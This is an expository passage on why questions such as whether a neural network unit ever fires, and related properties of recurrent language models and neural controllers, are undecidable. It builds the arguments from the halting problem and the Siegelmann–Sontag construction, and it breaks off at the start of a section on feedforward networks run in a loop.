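# Undecidability of questions about whether a neural network unit ever activates

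## What does it mean to ask whether a unit ever activates?

A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Logicians found the first such questions in the 1930s, in logic and in the behaviour of idealised computing machines. Some questions about artificial neural networks are also undecidable, including some about a single component, such as whether a particular neuron will ever become active.

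A unit is a small component of a neural network that holds a number. It may be a neuron, one coordinate of a list of numbers inside the network, or a direction that researchers picked out because it seems to track something in the input. The unit activates, or fires, when its number rises above a fixed threshold, normally zero.

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks often say that a unit represents a feature, for instance that it fires on text about dogs. Part of what they mean is that the unit fires only on such text, or that it fires on all of it, and either is a claim about every possible input. To check that the unit fires only on text about dogs, one has to know whether it ever fires on anything else.

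### A unit and its rule

A typical unit gets its number in two stages. It multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and adds one more constant, the bias. Then it puts the total through an activation function. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, counts the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, among the most widely used of these functions. ReLU leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero:

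$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

For example, a unit with two inputs, both with weight 1, and a bias of −3 has the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$. If each input can only be 0 or 1, there are four possible pairs of inputs, and the total inside the brackets is −3 for (0, 0), −2 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and −1 for (1, 1). ReLU turns all of these into zero, so the unit never activates. We can also prove this without checking each case, because two numbers that are at most 1 cannot add up to more than 3.

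With a bias of −1, the same unit fires only on (1, 1). The course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) use the general version as a building block. A unit that adds up $m$ inputs, each 0 or 1, with a bias of $-(m-1)$ reaches 1 only when all the inputs are 1.

Whether a unit ever activates depends on the allowed inputs as well as the bias, so the question has to specify them. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ may each be 2, the original unit activates, since 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.

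### Three readings of "ever"

The unit above computes its value once. In a recurrent network, the units feed their values back in as inputs to the next step, and the network can run indefinitely. So "ever" can also mean "at any later time".

Here is a small recurrent network with two units, $c$ and $u$, which both start at 0. The single input $x$ is either 0 or 1 and stays the same for the whole run.

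$$c_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(c_t + x), \qquad u_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(c_t - 3)$$

If $x$ is 0, then $c$ stays at 0 and $u$ does too. If $x$ is 1, then $c$ counts the steps, reaches 4 at step 4, and $u$ fires for the first time at step 5. Whether $u$ ever fires now depends on what "ever" ranges over:

- Over time, on one input: no if $x$ is 0, yes if $x$ is 1.
- Over all inputs, for a fixed number of steps: no if the network runs for four steps, yes if it runs for five.
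- Over all inputs and all times: yes.

"Ever" can refer to time steps or to inputs, depending on the paper. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) concerns time steps on a single input. (PSPACE-hardness describes how much computing a problem takes.) The network starts with only its input neuron switched on, and the question is whether its output neuron switches on at some later step. Claims about features must instead cover a range of inputs, which is infinite if the inputs are texts of any length. A recurrent network that takes in one symbol per step runs longer on longer texts, so its inputs and running time cannot vary independently.

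### The halting problem

Cappello's *Limits of Algorithmic Computation*, lecture notes from the University of California, Santa Barbara, defines a problem as a set of related statements, each either true or false. Computer scientists call this a decision problem. One such problem contains the statement "unit $u$ of network $N$ fires at some step on input $x$" for every choice of $N$, $u$ and $x$. The problem is decidable if a single algorithm correctly determines whether each statement is true, and undecidable otherwise.

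Proving that no algorithm exists requires an exact definition of an algorithm, and the standard one is the Turing machine. It has a finite list of states, a tape of squares that can each hold one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. The current state and the scanned symbol completely determine the next step, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains. For each pair of state and symbol it covers, a finite table lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter. The machine halts if it reaches a pair for which the table has no rule. Neither the tape nor the running time is limited. Turing machines can compute anything that ordinary computer programs can, so if no Turing machine can solve a problem, no program can either.

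The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual argument that no algorithm can do this. Suppose that some algorithm H could. Then we could write a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If H returns yes, q loops forever; if H returns no, q stops. Now suppose we run q on its own text. If q halts, then H returned yes, so q loops forever. If q does not halt, then H returned no, so q stops. Both cases are contradictions, so H cannot exist.

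Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, showed that no machine can determine, from the description of an arbitrary machine, whether that machine ever prints a given symbol. This is closer to the question about units than the undecidability of the halting problem, which textbooks usually credit to the same paper. Strictly speaking, the halting result is not in the paper, because Turing designed his machines to run forever. Hamkins and Nenu find the self-referential argument for it in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, discusses the evidence that the name, at least, comes from a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu point out that each problem translates easily into the other. One can treat the printing of the symbol as the signal to stop, or make a program print a special symbol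 just before it halts.

### From halting to entering a state

Most results in this field rely on translations like these, which are called reductions. Lee (2014), in *Assignment 2* from a University of Washington course, recalls that a reduction of problem A to problem B is a computable function that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If B were decidable, A would be too, because we could translate any instance of A and run the algorithm for B on the result. So if A is undecidable, B is too.

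The direction matters. It is easy to write a program that halts exactly when a given number is even, and this reduces evenness to halting, but evenness does not become undecidable as a result. The known unsolvable problem has to be the one that gets translated. (The wording in the literature is not uniform. Rodger, in *Decidability*, a handout from a course at Duke, speaks of reducing B to A where most people would say A to B.)

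The classical problem closest to the question about units is the state-entry problem: given a machine M, one of its states q, and an input w, does M ever enter q when it runs on w? This is the "over time, on one input" reading with a state in place of a unit. Cappello proves it undecidable by a reduction from the halting problem.

Any machine M, run on any input w, halts only if it reaches a pair of state and symbol for which its table has no rule. Because the table is finite, we can list every pair without a rule. For each of these, we add a rule that leaves the symbol as it is, moves the head one square to the right and enters a new state q. We call the resulting machine M′.

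If M halts on w, then M′ makes the same moves until M would halt, and then uses an added rule to enter q. If M runs forever on w, it never meets a missing rule, so M′ never uses an added one, and no other rule leads to q. M′ therefore enters q on w exactly when M halts on w. If an algorithm could solve the state-entry problem, we could decide whether M halts on w by building M′ and applying the algorithm to M′, q and w. No algorithm decides the halting problem, so no algorithm solves the state-entry problem.

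For example, suppose M has one state, s, and one rule, which is to move right and stay in s on reading a 1. On the input 111, M moves past the three 1s and halts at the first blank because it has no rule for blanks. The edit adds the rule "in s, on a blank, move right and enter q", so M′ enters q on its fourth move. If M also had a rule to move right and stay in s on a blank, it would run forever. The edit would then have no missing rule to add, and M′ would never enter q.

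The translation from M to M′ is computable because it only edits a table, which doesn't require knowing whether M halts. In the proofs about networks, a unit takes the place of q. Marzouk calls this unit the halting neuron, and it stays at 0 until a simulated machine halts.

The reading that covers all inputs and all times has a counterpart for Turing machines. In *Homework #3*, also from the University of Washington, Ruzzo (2010) calls a state useless if the machine never enters it on any input, and asks students to show that no algorithm can tell whether a given state is useless. One way to prove this uses a trick that Cappello applies to a related problem. Given M and w, we construct a machine that erases its input, writes w on the tape and then behaves like M′. After the input is erased, the machine runs the same way every time, so q is useless exactly when M does not halt on w.

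Having infinitely many inputs does not by itself make a question undecidable. An exercise from Dartmouth asks for a proof that an algorithm can find useless states in finite automata, which have states but no tape to write on, and in pushdown automata, which have a single stack for memory. Of the three kinds of machine, the task is impossible only for Turing machines. For a finite automaton, the algorithm marks the starting state, then repeatedly marks every state that some rule leads to from a marked one, until it finds no new states. The unmarked states are useless. This takes a finite number of steps, even though there are infinitely many inputs. A Turing machine also has rules that lead from state to state, but whether it ever uses a particular rule depends on what it has written on its tape.

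### What running the system can show

If a unit fires at step 5,000, we can prove that it activates by running the network for that many steps. But 5,000 steps at zero don't prove that a unit never activates, because it may still fire at step 5,001. For example, if we replace the 3 in the counting network with 1,000,000 and $x$ is 1, the unit $u$ first fires at step 1,000,002.

A problem is semi-decidable if some procedure eventually confirms every yes answer. When the answer is no, the procedure is "not guaranteed to halt" (University of Scranton, *Notes on Topics from Linz's Chapters 9-12*). The halting problem and the state-entry problem are both semi-decidable, because we can run the machine and wait for it to halt or enter the state.

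This also works when the question covers all inputs, if the procedure alternates between them. It runs the first input for one step, then the first two inputs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. If the unit fires on the fortieth input at step 900, the procedure finds this in round 900. It can't finish the first input before starting the second, because the first run may never end.

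An undecidable problem cannot have both a procedure that confirms every yes and another that confirms every no. If it did, we could run the two side by side until one finished, and that would be an algorithm for the whole problem.

Fixing a generous waiting time does not help either. Cappello considers $f(n)$, the largest number of moves that any halting machine with $n$ states and three tape symbols makes when it starts on a blank tape. There are only finitely many such machines for each $n$, so $f(n)$ is a definite number. If an algorithm could compute it, one could run any machine with $n$ states and three tape symbols on a blank tape for $f(n)$ moves and, if it were still running, conclude that it never halts. But halting on a blank tape is undecidable too, so no algorithm computes $f$. By the same reasoning, no algorithm computes even an upper bound on it.

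Some endless runs are still easy to recognise. If a machine's complete configuration (its state, its tape and the position of its head) ever repeats, the machine must cycle forever. Hamkins and Nenu locate the difficulty in the runs that neither halt nor repeat. Reasoning can settle some of these runs even though watching them cannot. For example, suppose the counting network has a third unit, with $v_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(-c_t)$ and a starting value of 0. When $x$ is 1, the count keeps growing, so no configuration ever recurs. But $v$ never fires, because $c$ is never negative.

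### One network and a family of networks

Only an infinite collection of questions can be undecidable. Cappello gives the example of the problem "The Chicago Cubs will win the World Series in 2007", which is decidable because it contains only one statement. One program always outputs "true" and another always outputs "false", so one of them is correct, even if nobody knows which.

The same goes for one particular network with fixed weights, a fixed starting point and a fixed range of inputs. Its unit either fires at some point or does not, so one of those two trivial programs gives the right answer. For a finite list of networks, some finite table of yes-or-no answers is correct. The theorems rule out a method that works for every member of an infinite family, but they do not identify any particular network for which the answer is unknowable.

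Lecture slides from the University of Washington illustrate a single hard case with a short program that goes through the whole numbers one by one, looking for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a certain function. The program prints a message only if it finds one. When the slides came out, nobody knew whether it would ever print, but the answer was still a fixed yes or no. If the hypothesis is true, the program never prints anything. Running it for any length of time couldn't show this, but a proof of the hypothesis would.

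Proof is limited in the same one-sided way. When a program eventually prints a given symbol, the standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove it, as Hamkins and Nenu explain, because the record of the run is finite and a proof can go through it step by step. When a program never prints the symbol, there may be no such proof. This follows from the undecidability of state entry. Suppose a set of axioms had no false theorems, had proofs that a computer could check, and proved every true statement of the form "this machine never enters this state on this input". Then one could decide whether a machine enters a state by running it while searching through all possible proofs, since either the machine would enter the state or the search would find a proof that it never does. No algorithm can decide this for every machine, so for any set of axioms that meets the first two conditions, some machine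 never enters the state in question but the axioms don't prove it. Stronger axioms may prove it for that machine, but there will be another machine for which they don't.

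## How does the halting problem become a question about one neuron?

For any Turing machine M, we can add rules to its table so that the new machine M′ enters a special state q exactly when M halts. To turn this into a question about a neuron, we need a network that simulates M′ step by step, with one unit that stands for q. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) showed how to build such a network for every Turing machine.

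Each of their networks is recurrent and has a fixed, finite number of units. Instead of applying ReLU, each unit clips its total to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping is the difference of two ReLUs:

$$\mathrm{sat}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

The difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ is 0 when $x$ is negative, because both terms are 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first term is active, so the difference is $x$. Above 1 the terms are $x$ and $x - 1$, so the difference is 1. The weights, biases and starting values are all rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers), and the network computes with them exactly.

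The main obstacle is storing the tape, which can grow without limit while the number of units stays fixed. A few units therefore have to hold a tape of any length in their values. Jordan Pollack had already designed a universal network in 1987, but its units could multiply each other's values, and he conjectured that universality required this. In her doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Siegelmann (1993) recalls that many researchers believed this for a time. The construction uses only weighted sums and clipping, which refutes the conjecture.

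### From a tape to two stacks

A stack is a list of symbols that a machine can read and change only at one end, the top. The machine can push a symbol onto the top or pop the top symbol off.

Two stacks can simulate a tape. We cut the tape just to the left of the head. The left stack holds everything to the left of the cut, with the nearest symbol on top. The right stack has the scanned symbol on top and the rest of the tape to the right below it. If the machine writes a 0 and moves right, it pops the scanned symbol off the right stack and pushes a 0 onto the left one. To move left, it pops a symbol off the left stack and pushes it onto the right one. An empty stack represents the endless blank part of the tape.

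Suppose the tape reads 1011 and the head is on the third square. Read from the top, the left stack is 01 and the right stack is 11. After the machine writes a 0 and moves right, the left stack is 001 and the right stack is 1.

The stacks only need the symbols 0 and 1, because a machine with more symbols can write each of them as a short block of 0s and 1s.

### A stack inside one number

Siegelmann and Sontag store a whole stack in the value of one unit. They write a number in base 4, with one digit after the point for each symbol, starting from the top. The symbol 0 becomes the digit 1, and the symbol 1 becomes the digit 3. For a stack with symbols $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_k$ from the top down, the number is

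$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2a_i + 1}{4^i}$$

and an empty stack is 0. The stack 10, with the 1 on top, is therefore 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Every operation on the stack is now simple arithmetic:

| Operation | Formula | For the stack 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top | $\mathrm{top} = \mathrm{sat}(4q - 2)$ | sat(5/4) = 1 |
| Check that it is not empty | $\mathrm{nonempty} = \mathrm{sat}(4q)$ | sat(13/4) = 1 |
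| Pop | $4q - 2\,\mathrm{top} - 1$ | 13/4 − 3 = 1/4 |
| Push 0 | $q/4 + 1/4$ | 29/64 |
| Push 1 | $q/4 + 3/4$ | 61/64 |

Multiplying by 4 moves every digit one place to the left, so the first digit ends up in front of the point. That digit is 2 top + 1, which is either 1 or 3, and subtracting it leaves the rest of the stack. In the example, popping leaves 1/4, which encodes the stack 0. A second pop gives 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, the empty stack. Pushing does the reverse, dividing by 4 to make room for a new first digit.

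The digits 1 and 3 make reading the top symbol reliable. If the top symbol is 0, then $q$ is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2, whatever lies below it. If the top symbol is 1, then $q$ is at least 3/4. No stack has a value between 1/2 and 3/4, the only range where sat(4q − 2) is neither 0 nor 1. Ordinary binary fractions leave no such gap. The stack 1 would be 1/2, and the stacks 01, 011 and 0111 would be 1/4, 3/8 and 7/16, getting as close to 1/2 as we like. The output of a unit with fixed weights changes continuously with its input, so the unit couldn't give 1 for the stack 1 and 0 for all the others.

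The base matters less. Cotterell and colleagues use the same two digits in base 10, which makes the encoding easy to read. For example, they encode the stack 11101100, top first, as 0.33313311.

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) restates the encoding as $\sum w_i/4^i$, which uses the digits 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 3. The stacks 1 and 10 then both have the value 1/4, and the stack 0 has the same value as an empty stack, so the network can't detect where a stack ends. Replacing $w_i$ with $2w_i + 1$ fixes this. The difference doesn't affect the paper's results, because the simulation itself comes from Siegelmann and Sontag.

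### Switching operations on and off

At each move, the network has to carry out one stack operation and not the others. Suppose $v$ is the result of some operation, a number between 0 and 1, and $s$ is a control unit whose value is 1 if the machine's table calls for that operation and 0 if it doesn't. We want $v$ in the first case and 0 in the second. That is the product of $s$ and $v$, but the units can't multiply. Instead, they compute

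$$\mathrm{sat}(v + s - 1)$$

If the switch $s$ is 1, the formula sat(v + s − 1) becomes sat(v), which is $v$. If $s$ is 0, it becomes sat(v − 1), which is 0 because $v$ is at most 1. For example, popping the stack 10 gives $v$ = 1/4, so the formula gives sat(1/4) = 1/4 with the switch on and sat(−3/4) = 0 with the switch off.

The network can therefore compute all the possible results at once and add them up:

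$$q_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{sat}(q + s_{\text{keep}} - 1) + \mathrm{sat}\!\left(\tfrac{q}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} + s_{\text{push 0}} - 1\right) + \mathrm{sat}\!\left(\tfrac{q}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4} + s_{\text{push 1}} - 1\right) + \mathrm{sat}\!\left(4q - 2\,\mathrm{top} - 1 + s_{\text{pop}} - 1\right)$$

Exactly one of the four switches is 1, so three of the terms vanish and the sum is the new stack.

The machine's table determines the values of the switches. Each state has a unit whose value is 1 if the machine is in that state and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is the unit for some state, a rule for reading a 1 in that state applies when sat(p + top − 1) is 1. A rule for reading a 0 applies when sat(p + nonempty − top − 1) is 1, and a rule for reading a blank applies when sat(p − nonempty) is 1. Each rule's unit then turns on the switches for that rule and the unit for the next state. Siegelmann and Sontag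 cover all cases at once with the lemma that any yes-or-no function of the stack readings can be written as a weighted sum of units like these.

These calculations depend on each other, so they can't all happen in one step. In the 1992 network, one move takes four steps: some units read the stacks, others combine the readings with the state, others compute the candidate stacks, and a last group adds them up. In the three steps between moves, the unit for the halting state could take on meaningless values, and a single false activation would invalidate the reduction. To prevent this, four more units pass a 1 around a loop to track the steps, and one of them sends the halting unit a large negative input at every step except the fourth.

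Siegelmann's thesis gives a faster version that makes one move per step. It keeps the four terms of the sum above in four separate units, instead of assembling the stack in one unit, and reads the top directly from each of the four.

### A network with two units

The machine M from the state-entry example needs only a very small network. M moves right over a row of 1s, and M′ enters q at the first blank. The network below is not in either of these works, but it uses only their formulas.

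Since M′ never moves left, we can ignore the left stack. The right stack contains only 1s, so popping always subtracts 3. One unit, $r$, holds this stack, and another, $h$, stands for the state q:

$$r_{t+1} = \mathrm{sat}(4r_t - 3), \qquad h_{t+1} = \mathrm{sat}(1 - 4r_t)$$

The input 111 gives $r$ a starting value of 3/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 63/64, and $h$ starts at 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
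| $r$ | 63/64 | 15/16 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| $h$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The unit $h$ fires at step 4, and M′ enters q on its fourth move. If M also had a rule for moving right on blanks, no rule would lead to q, so all the weights into $h$ would be 0 and it would never fire.

### The halting neuron

In the general construction, the first unit starts with the encoding of the input $w$, and every other unit starts at 0. Siegelmann and Sontag prove that if the machine never halts on $w$, the second unit stays at 0 forever. If the machine halts, the second unit stays at 0 until some step, when it becomes 1 and the first unit holds the encoded output.

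The second unit is the halting neuron. Marzouk and de la Higuera restate the theorem as a corollary about its value $h_t$ at step $t$:

$$M \text{ halts on } w \iff \text{there is a step } T \text{ with } h_T = 1 \text{ and } h_t = 0 \text{ for all } t < T$$

A program can compute the network's weights from the machine's table, so the construction is a reduction from the halting problem. Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every rational recurrent network, every set of starting values and every unit, whether the unit ever fires. Siegelmann and Sontag draw the same conclusion about whether a unit ever takes the value 0. A unit that computes 1 − h turns one question into the other.

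The question is undecidable even for a single set of weights. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program given as part of their input. Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that 1,058 units are enough to simulate one, and Siegelmann's thesis reduced this to 886. In this network, the digits of the first unit's starting value encode both the program and its data. Undecidability requires infinitely many questions, and here each question has a different starting value but the same weights.

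So far the input has been part of the starting state, but it can also arrive one symbol at a time. Siegelmann and Sontag add an input line for the symbols and a second line that is 1 as long as symbols are still coming. A new unit $y$ pushes each symbol $u$ onto a stack:

$$y_{t+1} = \mathrm{sat}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{4}y_t + \tfrac{1}{2}u_t + \tfrac{1}{4} + g_t - 1\right)$$

Here $g$ is the second line. When $g$ is 1, the formula is the same as for pushing $u$. When $g$ is 0, the total is negative and $y$ goes to 0, but by then other units have passed on the finished stack. The symbols arrive in reverse order so that the first symbol ends up on top.

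This version starts with every unit at 0, so we can ask whether any input ever makes the halting neuron fire. That question is also undecidable. We can build a network that simulates a machine that erases its input and then runs M on a fixed $w$, as in the proof about useless states. The network's halting neuron fires on every input if M halts on $w$, and on no input otherwise.

### Replacing the clipped units with ReLUs

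Modern networks rarely use clipped units, but two ReLUs can replace each one. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) gives the details. If a unit clips the total $v$, the two ReLUs that replace it have the values ReLU(v) and ReLU(v − 1). Any unit that took the clipped value as input now takes the first ReLU with the old weight and the second with that weight negated.

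The first ReLU of the halting pair is positive exactly when the clipped unit was, so it outputs 0 until the machine halts and then becomes positive. To get a single unit that reaches exactly 1, we can add one that computes the ReLU of the difference between the two, which responds to halting one step later.

The simulation needs an activation function that cuts off values at 0. Marzouk and de la Higuera suggest that the result extends to any computable activation function that is linear between 0 and 1, but this is too broad because it includes the identity function. In a network of $N$ units with the identity activation, each value of a unit is a fixed linear combination of its previous $N + 1$ values. If the unit is at 0 for the first $N + 1$ steps, it stays there forever, so running the network for $N + 1$ steps shows whether the unit ever leaves 0.

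### How one silent neuron affects the whole network

Once a network contains a halting neuron, we can make its other properties depend on whether that neuron fires. Siegelmann and Sontag note that no algorithm can determine whether a network ever settles down, meaning that all its values stop changing. One way to see this is to add a unit that alternates between 0 and 1 until the halting neuron fires. We add a second unit that switches to 1 when the halting neuron fires, stays there, and sends every other unit a negative input large enough to hold it at 0. The network then settles down if and only if the machine halts.

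Other results of this kind concern language models. A recurrent language model reads a string one symbol at a time and, after each symbol, gives a probability for each possible next symbol and for the end of the string. The weight of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols and the probability that it ends after the last one. The model computes these probabilities from scores, each of which is a weighted sum of the values of its units plus a constant. Marzouk and de la Higuera use a version in which each probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its score.

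Chen and colleagues explain that Siegelmann and Sontag's network can keep computing for as long as necessary after it has read its input, but a language model stops at the last symbol. The proofs therefore use the input as a clock. The alphabet has only one letter, a, and the data for the simulated machine are in the starting state. Reading a string of $n$ letters, written $a^n$, then runs the simulation for $n$ more steps.

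At each step, a language model adds the current symbol's embedding, a list of numbers, to its units. For the simulation to work, we need every symbol, including the marker for the start and end of the string, to have the same embedding, made up of the biases of the original network. All strings of the same length then have the same effect, and the simulation runs undisturbed. Chen and colleagues carry the biases over in this way. Marzouk and de la Higuera's version of the simulation theorem allows any embeddings, which can't be right, because an embedding that adds 1 to the halting neuron would make it fire immediately, and one with large negative numbers would wipe out the stacks. Marzouk's thesis contains the same theorem, but there the simulation runs on the empty string, so no letters can interfere, whereas the proofs about language models do feed it letters.

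### Comparing a network with a one-state automaton

With this correction, Marzouk and de la Higuera's main result is easy to prove. The proof uses an automaton with a single state, which at each step produces an $a$ with probability 1/2 and otherwise stops. It therefore gives $a^n$ the weight $1/2^{n+1}$.

We take the network that simulates $M$ on $w$, set the score for the letter a equal to the value of the halting neuron, and fix the score for the end of the string at 0. As long as the halting neuron stays at 0, both scores are 0 and both probabilities are 1/2, exactly as in the automaton. If the neuron reaches 1 at step $T$, the probabilities at that step become 2/3 for another a and 1/3 for the end. The string $a^T$ then has weight $(1/2)^T \times 1/3$, compared with $(1/2)^{T+1}$ in the automaton.

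The network and the automaton therefore agree on all strings exactly when M never halts. So no algorithm can determine whether a recurrent language model is equivalent to an automaton, even if the automaton is as simple as this one. No algorithm can compute the distance between the two either, for any measure of distance that is 0 only for equivalent models, because checking whether the distance is 0 would tell us whether they are equivalent.

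This matters in practice because researchers try to explain recurrent networks by extracting automata from them. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that no general method can confirm that such an automaton matches the network exactly. If the match only has to hold for strings up to length $m$, we can check it by running the network on each of them. But this problem is EXP-hard, so in the worst case the time it takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem, including the number of digits in $m$.

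### Four more undecidable problems

Chen and colleagues had already proved four problems about recurrent language models undecidable. They computed probabilities in the standard way, with powers of $e$ instead of powers of 2.

Two of the proofs work like the one above. The equivalence problem is to decide whether two networks assign the same weight to every string. One of them can be a trivial network that always gives the letter a and the end of the string a probability of 1/2 each, which makes it the same as the one-state automaton. Marzouk and de la Higuera's theorem therefore follows easily from this one.

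The minimisation problem is to decide whether some network with at most $n$ hidden units (the units between the input and the scores) computes the same weights as a given network. This is undecidable even for $n = 0$. A network without hidden units gives the same probabilities at every step, so it can replace the simulating network only if the halting neuron never fires.

The other two proofs need a more elaborate connection to the halting neuron. A language model is consistent if the weights of all finite strings add up to 1. If they add up to less, there is some chance that the model would never end a string. To make consistency depend on halting, Chen and colleagues add three units:

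- a latch, which is 0 until the halting neuron fires and 1 from then on;
- a clock, which goes up by 1 at every step;
- a ramp, which stays at 0 until the latch comes on and then goes up by 3 at every step.

The score for the letter a is the clock, and the score for the end of the string is the ramp minus the clock. Subtracting the first score from the second gives the ramp minus twice the clock, which can be positive or negative.

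If the machine never halts, the ramp stays at 0 and the end symbol's score falls 2 further behind the letter's at each step. The chance of stopping is about 12% at first, 2% at the next step, and then almost nothing. Finite strings together get less than 15% of the probability, so the model is inconsistent. If the machine halts at step $T$, the ramp starts to gain 3 per step while twice the clock gains only 2. The end symbol's score then leads the letter's by $t - 3T - 5$, which grows without limit, so the model is sure to stop eventually. Hence the model is consistent exactly when the machine halts.

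The same network can be used to reduce the halting problem to the best-string problem, which asks whether any string has a weight above a given number $c$. If the machine never halts, every string has a weight below 0.12. If it halts at step $T$, the string of $3T + 5$ letters has a weight of at least 0.25. (The paper gives $3T - 5$, but the chance of stopping reaches one half at step $3T + 5$.) With $c = 0.12$, the answer is yes exactly when the machine halts.

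If we know that a model is consistent, the best-string problem becomes decidable. We go through the strings one by one, adding up their weights, until we find one with a weight above $c$ or the total passes $1 - c$. The total must eventually pass $1 - c$ because the weights add up to 1. Once it does, the remaining strings share less than $c$ between them, so none can have a weight above $c$. Marzouk and de la Higuera use the same idea to decide whether a consistent network and a consistent probabilistic automaton differ by more than $c$ on any string.

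But no algorithm can check for every model whether it is consistent, and the search may never end for an inconsistent one. Even for consistent models, the search can take extremely long. Chen and colleagues prove that the length of the best string can exceed any computable function of the network's size. This is because the best string in the network above is longer than the Turing machine's run, and no computable function of a machine's size limits how long it can run before halting. If we only consider strings up to a length that is polynomial in the network's size, the problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

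Researchers chose the weights of all these networks for the proofs, and the theorems don't imply that training produces anything like them. In their one result about training, Chen and colleagues describe a two-layer network that has reached a local optimum on a data set containing only the string "a", so further training leaves it unchanged. The network gives "a" and the end of the string equal chances in the two predictions that the data test. After that, it becomes more and more certain that another "a" will follow, so it is inconsistent. Training can therefore leave a network's behaviour on longer strings unconstrained. However, this network only counts, and no question about it is hard to decide.

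### Where the construction breaks

Cotterell and colleagues name unlimited computing time between symbols and unlimited precision as two unrealistic assumptions behind the simulation. The language-model proofs don't require unlimited time between symbols because they allow inputs of any length, but all the proofs in this section require unlimited precision.

The construction needs unbounded precision in the values of its units, not in its weights. Siegelmann points out that the weights can be fractions with denominators up to 4 and numerators between −4 and 8. Marzouk's thesis describes its networks as having finite precision, which is true of the weights. But each symbol on a stack takes up two binary digits, so a stack of a million symbols needs two million digits in one unit. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) also objects that a neuron holding a whole tape soon runs into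 the limits of the hardware.

Even a small rounding error can erase a symbol from the stack. Suppose each unit keeps only four binary digits after the point, rounding every value to the nearest multiple of 1/16. The stack 10 is encoded as 13/16, which needs no rounding. Pushing a 1 should give 61/64, but the unit rounds this to 15/16, which encodes the stack 11. The 0 at the bottom is lost, so after two pops the machine finds a blank where it should read a 0.

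The error is worse for the stack 111, whose value, 63/64, rounds to 1, which doesn't encode any stack. Its top reads as 1, and popping gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 again, so the simulation never runs out of 1s to read. In the two-unit network, $r$ now starts at 1 and stays there, since sat(4 − 3) = 1, so $h$ never fires even though the machine halts on 111.

Using more digits only postpones this failure to longer rows. In the common 64-bit number format, which keeps 53 significant binary digits, the two-unit network works correctly on a row of 26 ones. A row of 27 ones has the value $1 - 2^{-54}$, which rounds to 1, so $h$ never activates.

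The general construction fails at a fixed precision, whatever encoding it uses. A particular recurrent network then has only finite memory, as *Neural Computers* (2026) points out, so it cannot simulate every Turing machine. According to *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), researchers have built Turing-complete networks from neurons of bounded precision, but only by attaching a stack or another memory that can grow.

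## What happens when a network without memory is run in a loop?

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, then stops and keeps nothing for the next run, so running it once shows whether a unit fires on a particular input. But if each output becomes the next input, the values going around the loop act as a memory, and the loop can continue indefinitely.

Controllers and language models both run in such loops. A controller repeatedly reads the state of the machine it steers, and a language model repeatedly reads the text it has written so far.

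### A controller in a loop

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, study feedforward networks that steer a physical system, which control engineers call the plant. In each round, the network $N$ reads the plant's state $x$ and computes a control signal, and the plant $P$ moves to a new state:

$$x_{t+1} = P(x_t, N(x_t))$$

The reachability problem is to determine whether the system can ever get from a given set of starting states to a given set of target states. If the targets are dangerous states, such as a collision, a "no" means the controller is safe.

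A complicated plant can make this problem undecidable even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that it is also undecidable for the trivial plant $P(x, u) = u$, which returns the control signal as the new state, so all the computation takes place in the network.

### Two-counter machines

The proof doesn't store a tape in the digits of a fraction. Instead, the network simulates a two-counter machine, a program with numbered lines and two counters, $c$ and $d$, that hold whole numbers. The program starts at line 0 with both counters at 0. It has four kinds of instruction:

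- INC(c) adds 1 to $c$ and goes to the next line.
- DEC(c) subtracts 1 from $c$, unless $c$ is already 0, and goes to the next line.
- JZ(c, m), short for "jump if zero", goes to line $m$ if $c$ is 0 and to the next line otherwise.
- STOP, which is always the last line, ends the program.

The first three also exist for $d$. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it reaches STOP.

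Two counters are enough because whole numbers can encode stacks. If we write a 1 in front of a stack of 0s and 1s and read the result as a binary number, pushing a 0 doubles the number and popping halves it. A program can double a number with a loop that repeatedly takes 1 from one counter and adds 2 to another. Two stacks take two counters, and the loops use a third. We can then store the three values $x$, $y$ and $z$ in one counter as $2^x 3^y 5^z$ and use a second counter for the loops. Adding 1 to $x$ doubles the stored number, and $x$ is 0 exactly when that number is odd.

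### One round as a feedforward network

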